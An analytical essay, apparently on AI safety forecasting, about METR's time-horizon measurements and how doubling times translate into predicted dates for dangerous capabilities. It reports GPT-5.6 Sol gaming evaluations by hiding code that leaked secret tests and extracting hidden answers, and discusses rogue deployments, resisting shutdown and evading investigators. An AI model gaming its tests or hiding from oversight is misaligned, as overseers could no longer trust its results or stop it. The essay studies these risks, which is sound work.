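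The suite was close to its limit for Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours and noted that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. METR gives no precise estimates above 16 hours and does not consider measurements in that range robust enough to extrapolate from. It had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. METR's *Progress Report December* (2026), which runs to February, already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. Within four months, the leading model no longer had the reliable starting point that the November method needs.

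A single horizon also doesn't show how much performance differs between kinds of work. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) describes a February and March assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. When progress was easy to verify, the models completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, such as recreating complex programs without seeing the source code. METR had expected models to fail more often than not at a similar task, rebuilding a Flash game. The bound may have held on average across METR's suite but been much too low for jobs of this type.

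### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

A model from after the six months is arguably the best test of the November bound. METR had backdated its starting point by 60 days, so its April figure was for what OpenAI might have internally by then. On the same assumption, the public would see such a model in June. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June.

The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same kind of scaffold.

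METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, gave Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating raised the estimate to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

Each way of counting cheating attempts has a flaw. Counting an attempt as a success credits the model with an ability it may lack. Counting it as a failure may be too harsh, because the model might have completed the task honestly if it had tried. Discarding such attempts left METR without data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval was very wide.

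The problem had grown quickly. Smith reports in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* that GPT-5.4 scored 5.7 hours under the standard rules and 13 hours with cheating allowed.

| Model | Cheating counts as failure | Cheating counts as success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (old suite) | 2.7 hours | 3.8 hours | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 13 hours | 2.3 |
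| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours | More than 270 hours | About 24 or more |

It is therefore unclear from Sol's results whether the November bound held. The standard method's estimate of 11.3 hours is below both versions of the bound, but the estimates of 71 and 270 hours are far above them. METR used the standard method for its forecast too, so the bound held on a like-for-like comparison. But the confidence interval for that estimate extends to 40 hours, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the model existed in April.

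### Using the trend to judge the current model

METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Because the time horizon was no longer reliable, METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks.

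The trend helped show which measurement was plausible. From GPT-5.4 in March to Sol in June, a horizon of 11.3 hours would mean roughly one doubling in about three months, fast but in line with recent growth. A horizon of 71 hours would mean more than three and a half doublings in the same time, and 270 hours would mean more than five and a half. If jumps that large are rare, accepting one should require strong evidence, which test results full of cheating don't provide.

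This reasoning is sensible for a single model, but it reverses the order of the November argument. In November, METR measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, found that it was on trend and then projected the trend forward. In June, METR used the trend to help decide how capable the model was. An evaluator who did this repeatedly could miss a break in the trend by dismissing the measurement of the first model to jump ahead as an error. The other benchmark scores gave METR some protection against that mistake, but they came from OpenAI. The verdict was also fairly easy to support, since METR's summary addressed only the Critical threshold, not the lower High threshold.

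METR focused on what Sol could do because it thinks catastrophic risk from current models is limited more by their abilities than by their alignment. It was somewhat reassured that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, and that OpenAI detected incidents and shared them. METR thought this meant OpenAI would probably notice more dangerous tendencies too. It would worry more if future models appeared much better behaved, since they might have learned to evade detection.

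METR did not project a bound for the following months in its published summary on Sol. By then it was moving its forecasts out of evaluations of single models. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) sets out a plan to assess each company periodically and combine the results into a view of the whole industry. Extrapolation would be one kind of evidence, alongside capability tests, real-world impacts and information from the companies.

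The assessment of the four companies in February and March was the first of these. METR found that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it going against a determined effort to shut it down. This is compatible with the November verdict, because rogue replication requires an AI system to survive such efforts. But METR now expected more robust rogue deployments to become "substantially more plausible in the coming months", though its progress report gave no date or numerical bound for that warning.

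## How a doubling time becomes a predicted crossing date

A warning about "the coming months" becomes a dated forecast once somebody supplies three numbers: the best models' horizon today (h), the horizon at which they would cross the threshold (H) and the doubling time (D). The formula is:

time to crossing = D × log₂(H ÷ h)

The logarithm counts the doublings between the two horizons, and multiplying by D converts that count to months. The result is useful only if growth continues at the assumed rate, hours are a sensible unit for the threshold, and the scale measures the same thing at both horizons.

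### From 16 hours to a working month

Until November, METR's task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so 16 hours is a natural starting point. A working month of 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year, can serve as the threshold, though only as an illustration, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI defines its thresholds as time horizons. This threshold is 10.4 times the starting point, or 3.4 doublings away. With the old doubling time of seven months, the wait is about 24 months. At 4.3 months, the rate since 2023 on Time Horizon 1.1, METR's enlarged suite, it is 15 months. At 105 days, slightly faster than the latest published rate, it is 12 months.

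Predicting a calendar date also requires a starting date. The 16-hour estimate for Claude Mythos Preview dates from March 2026. Faisal reported a working week for GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September. Treating that as a 40-hour horizon gives a newer starting point, with 2.1 doublings to go.

| Doubling time | Crossing date, starting from 16 hours in March 2026 | Crossing date, starting from 40 hours in September 2026 |
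|---|---|---|
| 7 months | March 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4.3 months | About June 2027 | About June 2027 |
| 105 days | March 2027 | April 2027 |

Both starting points are rough, and the newer one comes from a different set of tasks. Even so, six months of new evidence hardly changed the crossing dates for the two faster rates, because the horizon grew at about that pace over those months. At the seven-month rate, the horizon would have reached only 29 hours by September, so the crossing date for that rate is now four months earlier.

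An error in the starting horizon shifts the predicted crossing date by the same amount however far away the threshold is. If the true horizon is twice the estimate, the crossing comes one doubling time earlier. ErnestScribbler found that horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or about eight months at the slowest rate and four at the fastest. Choosing the wrong doubling time is worse because the error grows with the distance to the threshold. Requiring a higher success rate also delays the crossing. If 80% horizons remain about a quarter as long as 50% horizons, requiring 80% success on month-long tasks would add two doublings. The same growth rates should apply, because METR finds very similar trends at both success rates.

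### Counting in model releases

Companies make safety decisions release by release, so it helps to convert the predicted months into a number of releases. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. OpenAI took about as long to get from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. At that pace, going from a 16-hour horizon to 167 hours would take nine or ten releases with a seven-month doubling time, about six at 4.3 months and about five at 105 days. Each new model's horizon would be about 28% longer than the last at the slowest rate and almost two thirds longer at the fastest. Starting from GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours, the horizon would reach 167 hours in about three releases at the fastest rate, and GPT-6.2 Astra was the first of them.

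Releases are an unreliable unit, though. OpenAI released at least seven successors to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max within a year, or about one every 52 days. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that a company could also split the same progress into a hundred small upgrades. And a new release need not have a longer horizon, as GPT-5.4's was shorter than GPT-5.2's. The trend gives the predicted crossing date, and the count is best read as the number of release decisions a company will probably make before then.

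### Choosing a growth rate

Estimates of the doubling time have fallen as newer models have entered the data. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gave it as about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The doubling time on Time Horizon 1.1 is 4.3 months (131 days), and the latest estimate is 3.6 months (about 110 days).

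Some of this apparent acceleration comes from changes in the tasks. The switch to Time Horizon 1.1 raised GPT-5's estimate and lowered those of two GPT-4 versions, which widened the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 by 1.3 to 1.9 doublings, although neither model had changed. The new trend also rests on fewer models, because METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 it had measured before. The rest were no longer available, needed different software or were too far behind the leaders to affect the trend. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, so the revision did not show that the original horizons were wrong, but modest shifts in opposite directions can considerably change the trend's slope.

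Epoch AI tested for acceleration more directly in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It fitted eight growth curves to the early data on each of four measures, checked how well each curve predicted the following six months, then added the next observation and repeated the test. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics results, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores. Two straight lines described the data best: one for older models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about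 a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change.

Lewis suspects that the acceleration is partly an artefact. METR's suite combines a set of very short software tasks with a set of much longer ones. A long task resembles many short ones in a row, so small gains in reliability have a larger effect on it. For example, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step task 35% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 60% of the time. A model family improving at a constant rate would therefore seem to speed up when it reached the longer tasks, and METR's trend bends upwards at about that point. Lewis thinks ECI could have a similar flaw, because it added many reasoning benchmarks at about the time reasoning models appeared. If so, the agreement between the two measures would not independently confirm the acceleration.

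Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. Even if the explanation is right, it doesn't make the older, slower rate better for forecasting. Leading models moved past the very short tasks long ago, so the recent rate describes progress on longer tasks, which are closer to any plausible threshold. But the explanation is a reason for caution whenever METR adds a new kind of task, because combining it with the existing tasks could change the slope of the trend again.

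### How the March 2025 projection turned out

In March 2025, when the best model had a horizon of about one hour, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the seven-month doubling trend and projected a one-month horizon in 2030. They calculated that using only models from 2024 and 2025 would bring the date forward by about two and a half years.

| Date | Seven-month trend, starting from 1 hour in March 2025 | Best measured horizon |
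|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| March 2026 | 3.3 hours | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| September 2026 | 6 hours | About 40 hours (GPT-6 Astra) |

The measurements come from three versions of the suite, but the tasks changed too little between versions to explain a sevenfold gap. On the seven-month trend, models would have reached 40 hours in about April 2028, a year and a half later than they did. The projection based on recent models was much closer. In a note for METR nine months after publication, one of the paper's main authors still counted the long-run slope and the 2030 date among its most important results and thought the paper had done well on both. The slope was a fair summary of the past, but 2030 now looks too late. Even if growth fell back to the seven-month rate now, models would reach 167 hours around the end of 2027.

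Forecasters have also erred in the other direction. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5 reached only 2 hours 17 minutes. The January forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* put the 80th percentile for the end of 2026 at around 40 hours, and models reached that level in September, eight months after the forecast.

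### Growth that speeds up or slows down

There is a simple argument that growth must eventually become faster than exponential. An AI that could do everything people can do, however long it takes them, would have an infinite time horizon, and a horizon that grows with a fixed doubling time never becomes infinite. The METR note calls this a good argument but says there is little data on how quickly the growth would speed up.

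The shape of the curve matters much more for a distant threshold than for one a few doublings away. Suppose that the first doubling takes 4.3 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last (an invented figure). Models would get from 16 hours to a working month in 13 months, instead of 15 with a constant doubling time. They would reach a three-year horizon, or 6,000 working hours, in 26 months instead of 37, and after 43 months the horizon would be infinite. According to the same note, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model in which changing this one assumption can move the arrival of a fully automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

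So far, METR's own measure shows little sign of such a curve. METR reports that an exponential fit the data for models up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* included later models and found almost equal support for the two, with weights of 0.55 for the exponential and 0.45 for the hyperbola. It also proposes a different horizon, the longest task at which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, and the weight on the hyperbola rose to 0.99. Because people also fail more often as tasks get longer, a model could become more reliable than them at every length, which would make this horizon infinite.

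The comparison depends on weak human data, because the testers had poor incentives to finish long tasks. On the fitted curve, they succeed at 22% of 16-hour tasks. Using that figure, the analysis projected that models would overtake people at every task length in September 2026. If people could really complete 80% of such tasks, the date would move to April 2027. Confirming either date would require human success rates on tasks far longer than those METR has timed. The choice of curve was also sensitive to which models the analysis included.

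AI's contribution to AI research could cause such a speed-up. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argued that if acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The argument followed a METR investigation which found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) drew a more moderate conclusion by splitting the feedback loop into stages. Better models clearly provide more research labour, more than Davidson had expected, but it is less clear that extra labour will keep producing faster research if computing power limits experiments. A twofold speed-up without such a bottleneck rules out the most pessimistic views, but a bottleneck could still appear later. The recent doubling time already includes the help that AI has given so far, so a forecaster who shortens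 it to account for that help counts the same effect twice. Only further acceleration would shorten it.

The main argument for a slowdown concerns reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Companies could expand this stage cheaply while it used a small part of the computing budget. Going from 1% of the budget to 10% is a tenfold increase, but once the share reaches 50%, it can at most double. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the budget, and the doubling time might return to about seven months. If the horizon started at 16 hours and doubled every 105 days for six months before this slowdown, it would reach a month after about 17 and a half months instead of 12.

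Proponents of this argument expected the slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but it had not appeared in METR's figures by November. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that inside OpenAI, the length of real research tasks AI could handle grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Steady growth on METR's chart also doesn't rule out a later slowdown. METR doesn't fit a curve that levels off, because before levelling begins, tiny changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

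### Stating a threshold in hours

Few people have tried to estimate how long a time horizon would be dangerous. METR uses a working month as a milestone for tracking progress, but its 20-hour ceiling from November 2025 was a level it considered safe. The AI Futures Project has gone further, extrapolating the 80% horizon to between about 3 and 125 years, according to Lewis. Those two figures are 5.4 doublings apart, or 38 months with a seven-month doubling time and 19 months with a 105-day one. With the threshold this uncertain, a better estimate of the growth rate would only slightly improve the predicted crossing date.

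Connecting task length to research speed is the difficult step. The METR note says the conversion requires data on how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for the AI, checking its output and doing parts of the work themselves. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation. If a model needs help half as often, the remaining failures may be more complex and take longer to fix. For some work where mistakes are serious and hard to detect, automation may not be worthwhile below a success rate of 98%.

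It is also unclear what a month-long task would be. METR points out that a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. In a single long task, later steps depend on what happened earlier, as when someone debugs a system in which each repair reveals another fault. Most human projects that last for months also involve other people, whereas METR's tasks are self-contained. METR asks whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who works entirely alone. No task in the suite involved interaction with a person, so the measurements could not settle this.

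Even the 50% success rate is hard to justify for tasks this long. The curve in *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* implies that METR's testers would complete only about 3% of month-long tasks. That extrapolation goes far beyond the data, but it suggests that a model could outperform people on such tasks well before it succeeded half the time. A threshold of 167 hours could thus be too high for some dangers and too low for others. Forecasters can at least show how the choice of threshold affects the predicted date by giving dates for several thresholds. A time horizon of 40 hours that doubles every 4.3 months would reach a working month in about 9 months and a working year in about 24.

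### Whether the scale keeps its meaning

Lewis makes the deeper objection that AI capability has no scale on which equal steps represent equal gains. Going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 30, but equal increases in hours of human work don't represent equal gains in capability. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that single upgrade would have been a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

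Plotting the logarithm avoids this absurd result but makes progress look much less dramatic. Lewis calculates that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to solving about 6% more of METR's tasks, so steady gains in the score appear as exponential growth in hours. This may be because the time a person needs rises exponentially with a task's difficulty, in which case a model that improves at a constant rate will have an exponentially growing time horizon.

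Much of this objection doesn't affect the predicted date. If models reach 167 hours in June 2027, they do so whether the chart's vertical axis shows hours, logarithms or test scores. The formula needs the hours to follow a reliable pattern, but the doublings don't have to be equal gains in intelligence.

But the scale influences which pattern a forecaster thinks will continue. Suppose the horizon has just risen from 8 to 16 hours in 4.3 months. It will reach 167 hours in 15 months if it keeps doubling at that rate, but in almost seven years if it keeps gaining 8 hours every 4.3 months. METR found that an exponential fitted past data much better than a straight line, but those data can't show that the same pattern holds for tasks much longer than any in the suite.

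Lewis's objection is more damaging to the threshold, because developers care about harm and no known rule converts a time horizon in hours into an amount of harm. Lewis recommends basing the argument about each risk on concrete indicators, such as incidents and insurance premiums for cybersecurity. For automated research, one such indicator is the pace of AI progress, which Anthropic uses for its own threshold. A time horizon can still serve as a warning that models are approaching new kinds of work, but it is a poor substitute for evidence of what models do in that work.

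### METR's November 2026 update

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review, Kinniment and colleagues at METR tried to extend the measurements by adding tasks that they estimated would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended tasks that require judgement. The exponential trend continued on the longer tasks.

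The models did much worse on judgement. METR's researchers found none of the AI evaluations they designed useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Designing a useful evaluation is part of AI research, so these results bear directly on whether models can automate it. The formula can't predict when models will be able to design useful evaluations, because a success rate of zero provides neither a starting horizon nor a growth rate. Even if the predicted date for week-long or month-long software tasks is right, models might still lack the judgement that automated research requires.

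Capabilities are "getting harder to measure", as the update's title says, partly because evaluators run out of difficult tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reported that by February, Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. It always failed the other five, but these are too few to distinguish it clearly from a stronger model.

Another reason is that METR relies on estimated lengths for most long tasks. The METR note cites a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that a consistent error in these estimates could have distorted the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler could not test for a related bias. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger testers, the testers' times would understate how long those tasks take an average professional, and the growth rate could be wrong too.

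Developers can also train a model on any task that a computer can grade, so a test made of such tasks may resemble the model's training more than it resembles real work. Cheating also makes the scores harder to interpret, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. Open-ended tasks avoid some of these difficulties, but people have to judge the results, which is slower and less consistent than automatic grading.

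Measuring a month-long (167-hour) horizon properly would take a lot of skilled work. If it required three successful human attempts at each of 20 tasks of that length (both numbers are made up for illustration), those attempts would take about 10,000 hours, or five person-years, and failed attempts would add to that. Ten people could do the 10,000 hours in six months, but with a doubling time of 105 days, the best models' horizon would have more than tripled by then.

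## Whether a trend in software tasks carries over to other domains

The crossing dates so far all come from tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The claim that the trend generalises could mean that models handle equally long tasks in other fields, that time horizons there grow equally fast, or only that software skills cover most of what a particular danger requires. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, models might be two years behind in a field but still improve there at the same rate. They might also hardly improve in a field that has no bearing on the danger being assessed.

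### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates horizons for nine existing benchmarks, mostly from public scores. Those scores are often a single percentage for the whole benchmark, which isn't enough to fit a success curve. For these, METR assumed that doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by about 80%, the average on its own suite, and found the horizon that would produce the model's overall score. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut usually came within 25% of the original estimates.

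The estimates of how long the tasks take humans were rougher. Thomas Kwa, who co-led the original time horizon study, attempted 28 problems from one mathematics benchmark to see how long they took, and used practice for job interviews to estimate the times for programming puzzles.

Software, programming puzzles, science questions and mathematics contests gave similar results. Horizons ranged from about 50 minutes to more than 200, and doubled every two to six months. When models had to operate a browser or desktop, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast, which put these skills roughly two years behind. (A fiftyfold gap is 5.6 doublings, or 23 months if horizons double every four months.) In one computer-use benchmark, more than 75% of a sample of failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks. Inaccurate clicking can't be the whole explanation, because models also did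 poorly on a benchmark where they could read a web page's underlying structure instead of a picture of it.

Tesla's driver-assistance software improved much more slowly. METR estimated how long it could drive before a person had to take over, and found that this time doubled about every 20 months. Tesla may not represent self-driving as a whole, since METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead but lacked the data to include it.

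Starting behind and improving slowly affect a forecast very differently. The table shows when models would reach a time horizon of 167 hours, or one working month, in four hypothetical fields. The 40-hour starting point is the September 2026 figure for software tasks, and 48 minutes is a fiftieth of that. The slow rate is the one METR found for Tesla's self-driving system.

| Horizon in September 2026 | Doubling every 4.3 months | Doubling every 20 months |
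|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | June 2027 | February 2030 |
| 48 minutes | June 2029 | July 2039 |

For some kinds of work, a time horizon has no useful meaning. On Video-MME, a test of questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If this trend continued, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes, but that doesn't mean it can do 17 hours of skilled work. METR suspects that questions about long videos take about as many steps to answer as questions about short ones, so video length would be a poor measure of difficulty. It left such benchmarks out of its main comparison.

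METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. But it noted that benchmark designers may choose fields where they expect progress soon, which would bias the comparison towards fast growth. It also noted that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, rely on skills that these benchmarks mostly don't test.

### Cybersecurity

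Several groups have measured horizons in cybersecurity. Agreement with METR's trend is only weak evidence of generality, because METR's suite already contains cybersecurity tasks.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on self-contained tasks such as attacking a website or working out what a compiled program does. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a doubling time of 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026, down from a November 2025 estimate of 8 months. These figures are for an 80% success rate, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI calculated that METR's software results over a similar period gave a doubling time of 4.2 months.

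Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were far above AISI's trend. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, so the suite could no longer measure its horizon properly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and put the model around seven months ahead of trend. By contrast, adding Mythos Preview to METR's software data shortened the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4. The comparison is uncertain because both suites were near their limits, but it suggests that progress can depart from the trend much more in one field than in a closely related one.

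Cyber horizons have also been shorter than software horizons. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025) applied METR's method to five sets of tasks and found a doubling time of about five months but a 50% horizon of six minutes, when OpenAI's o3 already had a horizon of 94 minutes on METR's suite. A more recent study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, involved ten security professionals. It put Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at roughly three hours, with a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. METR's figures are 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and six and a half hours for GPT-5.3-Codex. Lyptus allowed only two million tokens per task, which may account for part of the gap.

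AISI also uses "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to break into and take over. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest range, which has stronger security controls than an earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released about two months after Sol, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't show what the public can get them to do.

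### Everyday jobs and mathematics puzzles

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), the broadest study outside software, found a doubling time of 2.7 months, a figure that is easy to misread. The study had 41 models attempt 6,648 text-based tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations. Workers with relevant experience then made more than 60,000 judgements of the answers' quality. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits.

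Doubling task length raised the odds of failure by only about 8%, a tenth of the effect on METR's suite. METR would have excluded a benchmark like this from its own comparison, where it wanted an effect of at least 28% for most models. When task length has so little effect, a slight improvement in success rate greatly lengthens the horizon. Each doubling of the horizon here reflected only about two percentage points of extra success on a given task.

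Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate, which rose by 8 to 10 points a year. They also fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data and got a slope four times as steep. With that slope, a doubling every 4.3 months would add roughly 20 points a year to the success rate on tasks near the middle of the curve. By this rough measure, progress was less than half as fast on everyday jobs as on software, despite the shorter doubling time. The doubling time was also unstable, since in March, with fewer evaluations, they had put it at 3.8 months.

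The study is better evidence that progress is broad. Models succeeded at 55.6% of computing and mathematical tasks and 56% of management tasks, and newer models improved by similar amounts in most job families. However, each task came with all the information it required, and answers were limited to 700 words. Much of a manager's job is finding that information and dealing with people.

Time horizons grew faster on mathematics puzzles than on software tasks, from a similar level. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) analysed 3,840 attempts at 50 problems that require both mathematical insight and programming. GPT-5.4 had a horizon of 4.3 hours, compared with 5.7 hours on METR's suite, and the best models' horizon doubled about every 75 days. That rate is based on only seven models. The human times come from the five fastest solvers of each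 problem, so the horizons look shorter than they would if measured against more typical experts.

### What each threat requires

METR's narrow choice of tasks is partly deliberate. David Rein told Filan that METR concentrates on software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research because the threats it worries about most depend on them. Automating AI research doesn't require models to drive or nurse, so slow progress in those fields wouldn't delay that threat. Rein said in 2025, as a rough guide, that METR would be much more concerned once time horizons reached 40 hours, because companies might then be able to delegate weeks of work. GPT-6 Astra has since reached about that level.

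Rogue replication requires a wider range of skills, including obtaining money, deceiving people and resisting shutdown. The cyber results are relevant to stealing money and computing power. But AISI's earlier cyber ranges had no active defenders, and none of these studies measures a time horizon for deceiving people or surviving a determined search.

Human working time may also be the wrong scale for measuring how long an AI operation could survive. Staying hidden is more like driving, where the important measure is how long a system runs before a serious failure. Suppose, for illustration, that investigators had a 1% chance each day of finding and stopping an operation. The operation would have a 50% chance of lasting 69 days, whether the model spent that time on simple tasks or on very long ones. An operation with many independent copies could last longer, since investigators would have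 to find them all.

### Research judgement as a domain of its own

There is a good argument that the software trend is insufficient even for AI research, because deciding what to study may be a separate skill. Filan suggested to Rein that if AI needs five skills to improve itself, having four is very different from having all five. Rein called the worry legitimate. He hoped that METR's tasks were varied enough for their results to correlate with skills METR didn't measure, but METR had not checked this against a set of deliberately different tasks. METR's November 2026 finding that models designed no useful AI evaluations suggests that judgement does lag behind software skills.

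Holmes and Schmitt suggest a reason for such a gap. Models know a huge number of standard techniques and can solve most puzzles with one of them. Research often requires new definitions or partial theories before anyone can work on the problem, and researchers develop a feel for the problem over weeks or months. In June 2026, Holmes and Schmitt saw no clear evidence that models could compete with people at creating new tools, and they thought AI had not yet visibly accelerated mathematical discovery.

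Later results in mathematics are strong evidence that models cope well with harder problems. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with AI followed in November. There was already some evidence of this in the June data. Holmes and Schmitt found that, for most models, the effort AI needs grows more slowly with difficulty than the effort people need, the opposite of what the mathematician Timothy Gowers had proposed. When a problem took people ten times as long, GPT-5.4 needed about 4.4 times as many tokens per correct answer, although this counts only problems it solved at least half the time.

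These results make it hard to argue that models can't produce original ideas. They are weaker evidence about judgement, because a conjecture is a question set in advance and a computer can check the proof. OpenAI's test, in which models fix bugs from the company's own research, has the same limitation. A researcher deciding which experiment to give a month of computing time has neither a set question nor a quick way to check the answer.

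If judgement does lag, the delay depends on how well other work can make up for it. Economists describe this with an elasticity of substitution, σ. At zero, extra work on one task can't compensate for a shortage of another, and higher values mean that it increasingly can. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses 0.61 for research tasks, with a range from 0 to 0.83. Suppose that AI supplies unlimited amounts of everything except a share s of the original work, and people spend all their time on that share. The standard formula for tasks of this kind then gives a limit on the speed-up:

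maximum speed-up = (1/s)^(1/(1−σ))

The tenfold speed-up that concerned METR would allow people to keep at most a tenth of the original work if σ is zero, but about 41% if σ is 0.61. Models with poor judgement could therefore be dangerous if σ is 0.61 but fall well short if it is zero. The paper took 0.61 from Epoch AI's general model of automation, and the right value for choosing research directions could be much lower. The formula also leaves out limits on computing power.

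### If progress outside software is slower

If the software trend did not carry over to other domains, the predicted dates for week-long or month-long software tasks would still hold, since they don't depend on those domains. Predictions of AI research automation would hold only if people's remaining share of the work were small or other work could largely replace it. Otherwise, the date predicted from software would only be the earliest plausible one. A prediction of rogue replication based on software alone would be even weaker, because an AI could not replicate this way until it had the last of the skills it needed.

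Reassuring forecasts are more robust because a danger can be ruled out if models lack just one skill it requires. METR's November 2025 argument would therefore still hold if progress in other fields were slow, and would gain some margin. It is more likely to fail if progress is fast in a field that offers a way around the missing skill. For example, a model that was much better at breaking into networks than at long software projects might steal money and computing power it could not otherwise obtain, and a forecast based on its software horizon would then be too reassuring.

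## What messy real work does to the projection

Even within software, most paid work is less tidy than the tasks in METR's suite. If models do worse on untidy work, a projection based on tidy tasks predicts the crossing too early. The size of the error depends on how much worse they do and whether that gap changes over time.

### Scoring messiness

Messiness means the features of real work that test tasks often lack, such as unclear goals, other people and mistakes with serious consequences. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) scored it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a revised version of their time horizon paper. Two contractors and a researcher checked about a hundred of METR's longer tasks against a list of 16 features and gave each task one point for every feature it had. The list includes surroundings that change on their own, opponents who exploit mistakes, scoring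 rules that the instructions leave out, and having no way to check an answer along the way.

Two jobs of about an hour show the difference. In one of METR's tasks, the model works out from examples how to convert data between two formats and writes a script to do it. It can check the script against the examples, nothing changes while it works, and it can start again after a mistake. An invented example of a messier job, which would score about six, is finding and fixing the cause of afternoon slowdowns that sometimes affect a hotel's live booking system. Guests keep making bookings while the engineer works. If the system speeds up after a change, the reason may be the change or just fewer visitors, and a careless repair could permanently delete bookings.

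METR's tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

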